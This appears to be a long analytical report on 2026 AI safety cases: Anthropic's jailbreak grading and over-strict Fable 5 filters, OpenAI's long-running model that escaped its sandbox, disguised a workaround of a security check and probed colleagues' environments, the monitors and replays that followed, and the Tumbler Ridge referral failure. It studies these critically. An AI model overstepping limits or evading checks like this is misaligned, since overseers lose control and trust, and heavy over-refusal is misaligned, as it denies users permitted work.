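The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. Anthropic had meanwhile made its first large adjustment to the filters, which tightened them even though they were already too strict. It trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and warned that this classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging more often. It didn't publish how much more often, or how many attempts the 99 percent figure is based on.

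### Grading jailbreaks

The suspension exposed a disagreement about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone should act. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

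- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- On how many different tasks or targets does it work?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The sum gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for instance if no fix will be available soon, but may not lower it. If they answer "no further" to the question about available tools, they stop there and grade the jailbreak CJS-0.

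Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would get CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first, but when several companies use it, each can treat the others' models as tools that are already available. The baseline then rises with every release, whether or not anyone has judged the new level safe.

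In the draft, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The draft sets no response or deadline for lower grades. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new, which would make it CJS-0. Yet the technique led to a nationwide order, a suspension and a stricter filter. A company can't settle such disputes with its own scale unless governments accept it too.

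### False positives and complaints

Security researchers complained about the filters as soon as Fable 5 came out. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, who wrote that the model refused even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, found that asking for secure code triggered the filters. *Claude Fable 5*, published by IlSoftware.it, reported that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz had triggered them with standard cancer terminology. Understanding AI's reporter triggered a fallback by asking "What is protein?", although the same question worked soon afterwards.

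*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small pseudonymous test from launch week, asked the model 120 exam questions. The filters blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of 15 on virology, the more dangerous subject. They blocked none of the 15 on computer security, which suggests that the cybersecurity filter reacts more to practical tasks than to textbook knowledge. But with so few questions, the true block rate for computer security could be as high as 18 percent.

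*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, run in the weeks after the model's return. Fable 5 refused 17.4 percent of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 1,115 of 1,122 rare-disease cases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4 percent of either set. When the researchers reworded the refused rare-disease cases more neutrally, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them.

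The researchers couldn't explain why the refusals went so far beyond dangerous research, or why no blocked question had gone to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's documents largely explain both. Anthropic had announced in its launch post that most biology and chemistry requests would trigger a fallback, and developers have to switch fallback on themselves. The classifier was mostly working as Anthropic had designed it, which meant blocking harmless questions too. This affected some users far more than others. The average was under 5 percent of sessions, but that can include medical students who trigger the filter every day as well as mathematicians who never do.

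Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the filters were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users, and promised to reduce false positives. In its 12 June statement, it cited complaints about overly broad filters as a sign of the filters' strength. Such complaints are poor evidence of strength, since a filter can block many harmless requests and still miss a skilled attacker.

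### Loosening in August and September

Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules with expert advice, retrained the classifier and released it in early August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 percent fewer biology-related fallbacks in Anthropic's tests. Unlike moving a threshold, retraining can reduce both the harmless requests that are blocked and the harmful ones that are missed, because a better classifier gives the two groups more distinct scores. The filter still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic doesn't recommend the model for professional biology research.

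On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and began to let users search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the new filters "block 60% fewer false positives", and later that users of Anthropic's coding tool can expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. These are different quantities. If half of the earlier interventions had concerned vulnerability searches, permitting those searches would cut the total by 50 percent without making the classifier any more accurate. The 85 percent figure for biology is similarly hard to interpret, because the September post applies it only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Anthropic gave no starting rates for either figure, so users can't work out how often the filters still stop them.

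Anthropic adds in the Fable 5.1 system card that it chose a wide safety margin because the new model is more capable at hacking, and that the model's filters still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5. Filters may even block some harmless material more often than before. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, they blocked Fable 5 on 206 of 600 attempts and Fable 5.1 on 585. The cause is unclear, and could be a filter other than those for biology and cybersecurity.

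Anthropic is also opening access programmes that let verified security and biology professionals use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions. This could help the people most hindered by the filters' safety margin without loosening the filters for unverified users.

### The case for starting strict

Anthropic argues that it can undo a wrongful block but not a catastrophe. It estimates that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. When users objected to falling back to Opus about 5 percent of the time, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative was to use Opus all the time.

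This is a good argument for releasing the model with strict filters instead of holding it back. It doesn't help much in deciding how wide the margin should be or when to narrow it, because nearly all the evidence the company gets is about the harmless requests the filters block. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 lets through 7,000 more harmless requests and four more harmful ones. The company would notice the effect of the 7,000 within hours, because fallbacks and complaints would drop. The four would look like ordinary answered requests, and any attack they helped with might come months later with no visible link to Claude. A month without incident after the change would therefore be likely whether or not the margin had been preventing serious harm.

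A company that responds to the feedback it receives will therefore tend to loosen its filters too far. After loosening the filters, Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, and outside testers found no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters. But Anthropic published no catch rates from before and after either change, and tests with planned attacks can't measure how many real attacks the extra strictness had stopped.

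Anthropic could learn more by keeping the old classifier running in shadow mode and having reviewers read a sample of the requests that only the old one would have blocked. In the example, four of those 7,004 requests are harmful, so reviewers would need to read about 3,700 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the four. Language models could do much of the reading, though a skilled attacker's request may look like ordinary research to any reviewer.

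Such a review also requires access to the requests. At launch, Anthropic required all Fable 5 traffic to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. On the day it loosened the cybersecurity filters, it also let eligible business customers use the model with no data retention until a replacement was ready. The replacement, which stores the data in the customer's own cloud and by default leaves any human review to the customer, entered public beta only in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). For those customers, Anthropic gave up much of its ability to check past requests for misuse the filters had missed, just as it began to let more requests through.

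## OpenAI's long-running model: paused, tested again and restored

A company that tries out a model on its own staff can keep and read every session. That should make it easier to find what its safeguards missed than it was for Anthropic with Fable 5. In 2026, OpenAI gave some employees an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how the company paused the trial, added safeguards and then restored limited access.

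The model had taken unauthorised actions that OpenAI's earlier evaluations hadn't captured. In one case, it was told to report a result only on the company's internal chat, but it escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet) and posted the result on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and disguised its attempt after a security check blocked it.

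### Why checks on single actions weren't enough

Earlier models usually gave up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one kept trying and found a weakness after about an hour. Persistence can defeat a check that looks reliable in short tests. Suppose that a check stops 99 percent of attempts to get around it, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

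1 − 0.99ᵏ

If a model has a 1 percent chance of getting past a check on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of getting past at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. A model may learn from each refusal and do better than this, while a check with no weakness would hold however many times the model tried. Still, an evaluation built around short tasks would have measured something close to 1 percent.

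A series of permitted actions can also have an unacceptable result. For example, an agent might read a settings file, copy a password from it, open a database and save a table to a shared folder. A check of each action separately could pass all four, although together they leak private data. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards also had to check what outcome the whole sequence was leading to.

### The pause and the new safeguards

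OpenAI first paused internal use of the model, but didn't publish how long the pause lasted. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz saw it as a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own research.

The company then turned the incidents into evaluations that put the model in adversarial situations based on those where it had misbehaved. OpenAI wanted the tasks to match real use in kind and length. It reports that better results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use. That claim is central to the value of such tests, but OpenAI published no figures to support it.

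OpenAI then trained the model further to remember instructions during long tasks. It had found that its models became worse at this as tasks went on, and that the training kept the new model aligned for longer. Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the main problem. He thinks the model pursues its assigned goal even when this means overriding instructions and the user's obvious intent. The security-check incident supports him, because the model hadn't forgotten the check. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was working around it. The GitHub incident is less clear, since the benchmark's own instructions were to post there, and the model followed those instead of OpenAI's. OpenAI could test the two explanations by repeating the relevant instruction throughout a long task. If the model still broke the instruction as often, improving its memory wouldn't solve the problem.

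OpenAI also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm is false. According to AINews, an earlier OpenAI monitor reviewed its agents' coding sessions within 30 minutes after they ended, too late to stop a public post. A monitor that can halt a session also limits repeated attempts. If it stopped the model after three attempts in the example above, the chance of a success would fall from 63 percent to about 3 percent.

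Long sessions also produce more false alarms. If a monitor checked a harmless session after each of 1,000 actions, and each check had a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly pausing it, 63 percent of such sessions would be interrupted. Computing costs can also grow quickly. A monitor that reread the entire record after every action would read about 500,000 actions, counting repeats, in a 1,000-action session, so a practical design probably needs summaries or less frequent checks. OpenAI hasn't published the monitor's cost or its false-alarm rate.

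Finally, OpenAI made it easier for users to see what the model did during a long session and to review the monitor's interventions. This matters because the user decides what happens after a pause. A user waiting for a result has a reason to continue and may not understand why a technical step is dangerous. If the monitor catches 90 percent of harmful sequences and users correctly stop 80 percent of those, the combined system prevents 72 percent.

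### The replay

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations from internal use in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every miss to be low-severity. The company didn't publish the number of situations, runs, catches or misses.

The missing numbers make a large difference. If the replay contained 20 severe actions and the safeguards caught them all, the true miss rate for severe actions could still be as high as 14 percent, by the exact version of the rule of three. With 100 severe actions, all caught, the upper limit would be 3 percent.

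Running the same situations repeatedly wouldn't entirely solve this, because runs of one situation resemble each other. If n runs include m runs of each situation, and ρ measures how similar their results are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), they carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent runs. With ten situations, 20 runs of each and ρ = 0.5, the 200 runs are worth about 19.

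OpenAI acknowledges that a replayed model may not repeat its original misbehaviour, because of randomness and because the company can't perfectly reconstruct the environment. If the monitor flags nothing in a replay, the model may simply not have tried anything. The monitor's catch rate therefore has to be based on the misaligned actions that occurred in the new runs, and somebody has to look for the ones it missed.

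Randomness can also make a new safeguard look better than it is. Suppose the old safeguards catch 30 percent of misaligned actions, and which ones they catch depends on chance details of each run. Engineers collect 20 cases that the old safeguards missed and run them again without changing anything. If the model misbehaves again each time, the same safeguards will catch about six. The catch rate will appear to have risen from 0 to 30 percent even though the safeguards haven't improved. If OpenAI chose situations where its old safeguards had failed, it needed to replay them with the old safeguards too, and it doesn't report doing so. It is also unclear whether the replay used the retrained model. If it did, the result combines the effects of training and monitoring, and separating them would require running both versions of the model with each monitor.

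Re-scoring a recording avoids the problem of randomness because the recorded actions stay the same. OpenAI later did this with recorded runs from its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and found that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, according to CyberScoop. But a recording can't show what an agent would have tried after being stopped, and this was again a test on a known incident.

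The severity ratings are also open to question. OpenAI describes three of the misses. The model started another coding session with fewer restrictions than it needed, tried to get into other employees' computing environments, and issued a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop on its machine. The attempts to get in failed, and the shutdown command timed out. Mowshowitz thinks these cases "still seem not so great", and he has a point. If OpenAI rated them low partly because nothing happened, it gave the monitor credit for outcomes that were due to access rules and luck. A better rating would reflect what each action would have done if it had succeeded. The shutdown command might still rate low, since it could affect only one machine, but trying to enter other employees' environments without a good reason seems more serious.

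### Why a test on known incidents flatters the safeguard

Engineers who build a monitor after studying an incident know what to look for and will usually keep changing the monitor until it catches that incident. Testing it on the same incident later mostly confirms that they did this. Wu's output checker, for example, caught every old failure in its offline tests and none of the new ones.

Let s be the share of future misaligned actions that resemble known incidents, and let the monitor catch 95 percent of those and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones. Its overall catch rate is

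0.95s + 0.50(1 − s)

The monitor catches 86 percent of future cases if 80 percent of them are familiar, but 59 percent if only 20 percent are. Replaying the original incidents would give an estimate of 95 percent either way. The familiar share will probably fall as models become more capable and because the new safeguards block the old routes.

The replay includes only incidents that somebody noticed. This model was open about what it was doing, which made its misbehaviour easier to recognise. Mowshowitz warns that a model might escape for reasons it doesn't reveal, and that developers might never find out about those cases. He adds that training against visible misbehaviour could teach a model to hide it. A monitor that relies on candid explanations would do well in the replay but badly against a model that hides its misbehaviour.

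A held-out test, which uses cases that played no part in building the safeguard, would give a fairer estimate. OpenAI could run one in five steps:

1. Sort the known incidents into kinds, such as publishing without permission, getting around access rules and destroying data.
2. Set one kind aside, build the monitor from the others and fix its settings.
3. Run the model on many situations of the omitted kind and on ordinary harmless tasks, with the old monitor in some runs and the new one in others.
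4. Have reviewers who don't know which monitor was running label every misaligned action and its severity.
5. Repeat the test with each kind set aside in turn, then build the final monitor from all the incidents.

The rotation in step 5 lets a company with only a few incidents learn from all of them while still testing how well the method handles something new. Splitting incidents by date, as Anthropic did when it tested rapid repairs to its weapons filter, is simpler, but later incidents may closely resemble earlier ones. To show that a monitor catches at least 90 percent of held-out cases, OpenAI would need it to catch 29 independent ones without a miss, by the same calculation as for Anthropic's filter.

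Even this test would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour already on the list, so testers who haven't seen the monitor's design would have to invent others. OpenAI has since used a similar approach for containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October 2026) describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the boundaries of its training environments.

### Several weeks without a serious circumvention

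After the replay, OpenAI restored limited internal access. On 20 July it reported that it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards since redeployment began "several weeks ago". It didn't say how many sessions that covered. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of serious circumventions would be 1 percent of sessions if there were 300 sessions, and 0.01 percent if there were 30,000. For comparison, AINews reports that the earlier monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions in about five months.

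Mowshowitz points out that the word "serious" does not rule out less serious cases. "Observed" also covers only what OpenAI's monitoring could detect. On the day of the post, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack a week earlier, though in tests that ran without its deployed safeguards. The company then shut down the family of internal research models that had led the attack. If the long-running model belonged to that family, its restored access lasted only weeks.

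The safeguards also changed during those weeks. OpenAI had made the first version deliberately conservative, and it kept tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions "without weakening the safeguards". When a user reviews a pause and continues the session, OpenAI gets an easy but imperfect sign of a false alarm. It gets no such sign when the system misses something, as with Fable 5's filters. To support its claim that the safeguards were not weakened, OpenAI would have to repeat a held-out test after each significant change and publish the catch rate alongside the number of interruptions.

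### How limited the trial was

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and that limited use let it find problems, pause the model and fix them before expanding access. Its experience supports this argument, since nobody had listed these failures in advance and the company found them while only a small part of its staff could use the model. It also acted on what it found, which many staged trials do not require developers to do.

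The GitHub incident is weaker support for this argument than it first appears, because it happened during an internal evaluation. The evaluation measured how well the model could speed up the training of a small language model, but it also gave the model enough time and a reason to try to reach the internet. A safety test with the same task and amount of time, and an imitation of GitHub, could have revealed the behaviour without publishing anything. OpenAI could have run such a test before any employee used the model.

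OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The information it disclosed, a better way to train a small model, was harmless. If it had disclosed a password or a customer's data, pausing OpenAI's model would not have made that information private again.

Limiting the number of users offers less protection with an agent than with a filter. A faulty filter that acts on 1 percent of traffic can wrongly block only that 1 percent, but an agent with internet access may do all the damage it is capable of in one session. A staged trial of an agent should therefore also expand the agent's access in steps, starting with copies of outside services and adding real ones only after long tasks have gone well.

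Outsiders read about the pause only after OpenAI had restored access. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, reports that the Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wants outsiders to see more of what AI companies do before something goes wrong. An outside reviewer could have checked the size of the replay and the severity ratings before employees got the model back, without OpenAI having to publish anything about how the model worked.

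## A flagged ChatGPT account and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: finding the stage that failed

Detecting a danger achieves little unless somebody acts on the warning. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. The company banned the account but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old who had used it killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police. The case is useful for working out which stage of a safety process most limits the result, although it was not a planned trial.

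### What OpenAI knew and decided

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the main facts in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. After the automated system detected the account, human reviewers considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning". According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), a referral required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* reported that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed OpenAI contacted them only after the shootings. When the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account, which its system for finding banned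 users who return had missed.

Other details come from anonymous sources or from parties suing OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated the case and that some urged leaders to alert the police, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. The province alleges that reviewers judged the attacker a credible risk and recommended a referral, which leaders refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. The province's claims have not been tested in court. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* cites a report by Mother Jones that the banned account had discussed attacking a well-known shopping mall. Mother Jones also reported that ChatGPT described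 to the attacker how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom.

Altman apologised to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the deaths. The police already knew about the attacker's mental health problems and had taken guns from her home and later returned them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. US prosecutors allege that she discussed preparations with an American man from November 2025, five months after the ban. If so, officers who visited her in June might have found no plan. But they might have watched her more closely afterward or been more reluctant to return the guns.

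### Five stages and one product

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. With the response of the police added, the process has five stages:

1. Detection: automated systems scan what users write. They flagged the banned account.
2. Human review: trained staff read the flagged conversation in context. They found that it broke the rules.
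3. Account action: the company disables the account and looks for others belonging to the same person. It banned the account it knew about but didn't find the other.
4. Referral: investigators assess the most serious cases, and the company notifies the police if they see an imminent and credible risk. OpenAI considered a referral and decided against it.
5. Outside response: the police or another service assesses the warning and acts. This stage never began because OpenAI had sent no warning.

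The ban is on a separate branch, because a warning can reach the police whether or not the company closes the account. A warning that prevents violence therefore has to pass through the other four stages. If each must succeed, the overall success rate is the product of their rates:

P = detection × review × referral × response

Each rate is the share of truly dangerous cases that a stage handles correctly, out of those that reach it. With invented rates of 95, 90, 20 and 90 percent,

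0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.90 ≈ 0.15

The process succeeds in 15 percent of dangerous cases, although three of its four stages work at least 90 percent of the time. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 99 percent increases overall success to only 16 percent, while doubling the referral rate from 20 to 40 percent increases it to 31 percent. Making referral perfect would help far more than making any other stage perfect.

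| Stage | Rate now | Overall success if this stage alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 16% |
| Human review | 90% | 17% |
| Referral | 20% | 77% |
| Outside response | 90% | 17% |

Raising any one rate by 10 percent raises the product by 10 percent. Referral matters most in this example because it has the most room to improve. The referral rate could rise fivefold, while the detection rate could rise by only about 5 percent.

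The formula doesn't require the stages to be independent, because each rate covers only the cases that passed the earlier stages. But improving one stage can change the mix of cases that reaches the next. A more sensitive detector would probably add vaguer conversations, which reviewers are less likely to refer, so even the estimated gain from 15 to 16 percent is probably too high.

### The theory of constraints

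The idea of looking for the stage that limits the whole comes from manufacturing. Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who became a management consultant, popularised it in *The Goal* (1984), a novel about a manager trying to save his factory. He called the approach the theory of constraints and later set it out in five steps:

1. Identify the constraint, the stage that limits the output of the whole.
2. Exploit it by getting as much as possible from it as it stands.
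3. Subordinate everything else to it, so that other stages produce only what it can use.
4. Elevate it by adding capacity.
5. Once it no longer limits the output, return to the beginning, and don't let old habits become the new constraint.

Fenton, who ran the monitoring department of a large nonprofit in rural Tanzania, found that his own work was the constraint. His 25 data collectors ran eight large surveys a year, but he could analyse the results of only three. He first subordinated the fieldwork to the constraint by stopping new surveys until he had caught up, which left the field staff idle for months at a time. He then elevated the constraint by hiring another analyst for about 5 percent of the department's budget, and the output of reports rose by about half.

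A process like OpenAI's is limited in two ways, since each stage can handle only so many cases and also makes mistakes in the cases it handles. Fenton's claim that improving any stage other than the bottleneck has "exactly zero effect" on output applies only to the first limit, where, as on a production line, output equals the smallest of the stages' capacities. Reducing mistakes at any stage helps a little, because a dangerous case must be handled correctly at every stage. The company therefore needs to know both where cases are piling up and where it wrongly drops dangerous ones.

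### Was referral the bottleneck?

The warning about the banned account stopped at the referral stage, but one case can't show how often that stage fails. A referral stage that made the right decision 99 times in 100 would still fail occasionally, and the public is most likely to hear about a failure that ends in deaths.

The right fix also depends on why the stage failed. OpenAI says it applied its threshold and has since decided that the threshold was too high. If so, it needed a lower one. If British Columbia is right that leaders overruled their reviewers, a lower threshold might change little unless OpenAI also changed who makes the decision. The internal records from June 2025 should show which explanation is correct.

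The rule's requirement that danger be "imminent" causes a further difficulty, because the attack came about eight months after the ban. A reviewer could have applied the rule correctly in June and still not referred the case. Later conversations might have shown that the danger had become imminent, but the ban left OpenAI with no more conversations to watch on that account. A company that bans a dangerous user without a referral has to find the person's next account to notice such a change. OpenAI failed to detect the second account, and a looser referral rule alone wouldn't have fixed that.

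The 90 percent figure for outside response is the most doubtful number in the example. Police often have little legal power over someone who has only written about violence, and in Tumbler Ridge they already knew of serious problems in the household. If police prevented the violence in only 10 percent of the cases they received, the overall rate would be 1.7 percent. Doubling referrals would raise it to 3.4 percent, and the police response would be the limiting stage. Fenton misjudged the limiting stage in a vaccine trial. A shortage of bottles seemed to be delaying it, but he eventually realised that the trial would have had to wait for regulatory approval anyway.

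### The new referral rules

OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk before it refers a case to the police, but it now applies the test more flexibly. According to O'Leary's letter, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult decisions. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. These measures cover every stage up to the handover to the police.

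O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today. That judgment covers one known incident and was made by people who knew how it had ended. For a fairer test, OpenAI could mix the account with several hundred others that it had banned for violent content, and ask reviewers unfamiliar with the case to apply the old and new criteria. The company would then learn how many other people it would refer to the police under the new criteria, along with the attacker.

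A new rule also doesn't affect old cases unless someone reviews them again. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago". The shooting happened 16 days before the letter, so that work began before the shooting. O'Leary didn't say when the looser criteria took effect, but if they were already in force in January, a second review of earlier bans might have led to a referral.

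In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). OpenAI didn't specifically confirm that it would when BetaKit asked (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). By September, Solomon's office said the company had undertaken a review of past cases, but that it would be "premature" to call its measures sufficient, according to Narcity. The office gave no results. The number of old cases OpenAI referred to police after the review, and what the police found in them, would be the most direct evidence of what the earlier threshold had missed.

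OpenAI has published one figure on current referrals to law enforcement, more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation in the first half of the year, roughly 300 times as many per quarter. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material, whereas OpenAI decides for itself when to refer a threat of violence.

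OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Readers would need the number of flags, reviews, bans and referrals, and what the police concluded, to locate a bottleneck. Even these counts could mislead, because most flagged users are harmless and a steep drop between review and referral may be correct. Outside experts would have to reread a random sample of the cases that stopped at each stage to check whether they should have gone further.

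### Overloading the next stage

Lowering the referral threshold helps only if the police can handle the additional referrals. Suppose a company considers referring 10,000 users a year, 20 of whom will commit serious violence. Suppose also that the police can properly investigate 1,000 referrals a year and choose at random if they receive more.

| Referral rule | People referred | Dangerous people referred | Dangerous people investigated | Harmless people referred |
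|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 4 | 4 | 46 |
| Looser | 1,000 | 8 | 8 | 992 |
| Very loose | 5,000 | 12 | About 2 | 4,988 |

With R referrals and a capacity of C, the police investigate a share of

min(1, C/R)

Under the very loose rule, this is one in five. The company refers three times as many dangerous people as under the strict rule, but the police investigate only about half as many. The police would do better if they handled the most urgent cases first, though sorting 5,000 referrals takes time and vague threats are hard to rank.

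OpenAI's own reviewers face the same problem. If a more sensitive detector doubles their caseload, they must either leave cases waiting or spend less time on each. Under Goldratt's rule of subordination, OpenAI would increase flags only as fast as reviewers can read them, and referrals only as fast as the police can investigate them.

The looser rule has a drawback even when the police can keep up. It refers four more dangerous people than the strict rule, but also 946 more harmless ones, or about 237 for each additional dangerous person. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what the police do to the harmless people it refers.

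### Layers that work side by side

OpenAI isn't the only possible source of a warning. A parent, a teacher, another website or the police themselves may notice the danger independently. In a chain every stage has to succeed, but among parallel layers one success is enough. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Two layers that each catch 45 percent of attackers would together catch about 70 percent if they failed independently, but layers often miss the same attackers. Suppose that half of all attackers reveal nothing to anyone, and that each layer independently catches 90 percent of the others. Each layer still catches 45 percent overall, but together they catch only 49.5 percent, because both miss every silent attacker. The second layer therefore adds 4.5 percentage points instead of about 25.

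A chain of checks also produces fewer false alarms than parallel layers, where the false alarms from each layer add up. If detection flags 1 percent of harmless conversations, review passes on 5 percent of those, and referral sends 2 percent of the conversations that pass review to the police, only one harmless conversation in 100,000 reaches the police. The checks can miss dangerous cases, but they also protect innocent people, so removing a stage to speed up warnings could do more harm than good.

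Several organisations had different information about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. OpenAI had the conversations, and the police knew about the guns and her mental health. She had also used software from the gaming platform Roblox to make a game about shooting people in a mall, and Roblox removed the game the day after the attack. OpenAI's reviewers presumably had to judge how credible the threat was without knowing that police had once taken guns from the home. This is a strong argument for referring some uncertain cases to the police, who may have the information that settles them.

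### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a police officer. In its first statement after the shooting, OpenAI defended its caution by citing privacy and the distress an unannounced police visit can cause. The Straits Times reported that the human rights lawyer Cynthia Khoo warned against letting AI companies become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement".

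Mistakes are also hard to avoid. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* cites Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who says current technology can't reliably distinguish a novelist planning a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks only patterns across several sessions can reveal a credible threat, which would mean examining more of a person's conversations. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, adds that monitoring tools may flag members of minority groups more often. She also rejects the comparison with therapists, whom the law may require to warn a potential victim, because therapists are trained and can lose their licences.

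According to Rijo, a Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, a referral the company cited as a success. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Nobody has established his guilt. His lawyer denies it and says that investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the child's life or jailed a man who would never have hurt anyone. Anthropic found that its weapons filter worked better when it processed both sides of a conversation, and police officers deciding whether to arrest someone need the whole exchange even more.

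Fear of being reported to the police could also weaken the safeguard. People in distress might stop confiding in ChatGPT, and people planning violence might write less openly or use another service. If doubling the referral rate in the four-stage example caused detection to fall from 95 to 60 percent, the overall success rate would rise from 15 percent to only 19 percent, instead of 31 percent.

British Columbia replies that OpenAI already had the attacker's name and email address, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. This answers any claim that OpenAI wasn't permitted to report the attacker, but not the objection that many such reports would harm innocent people. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, accepts that a duty to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm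 the police. He objects more to a reporting threshold that nobody outside the company can examine. Under other proposals, companies would tell users exactly when their conversations may be shared, or an independent body would assess threats before the police learn who wrote them.

An independent body seems the most promising of these, because it could ask for more information without sending police to anyone's home. A milder first response would also justify a lower threshold, much as falling back to a weaker model allowed Anthropic to use wider filters on Fable 5. But the body would add another stage, with its own errors and delays, so it would need a fast route to the police for urgent cases.

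The law hasn't settled the matter. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told TechCentral.ie that a chatbot lacks the "special relationship" with a user that creates a therapist's duty to warn. Canada's federal government has proposed a Digital Safety Act and a commission to enforce it in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce harmful content and have crisis protocols for violence, suicide and self-harm, but it had not become law by late September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). Bruno wants Parliament to go further and make companies test their safeguards, document serious failures and report whether changes reduce harm, while giving users a fair way to challenge decisions.

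## OpenAI's agent monitoring: timing each step from detection to shutdown

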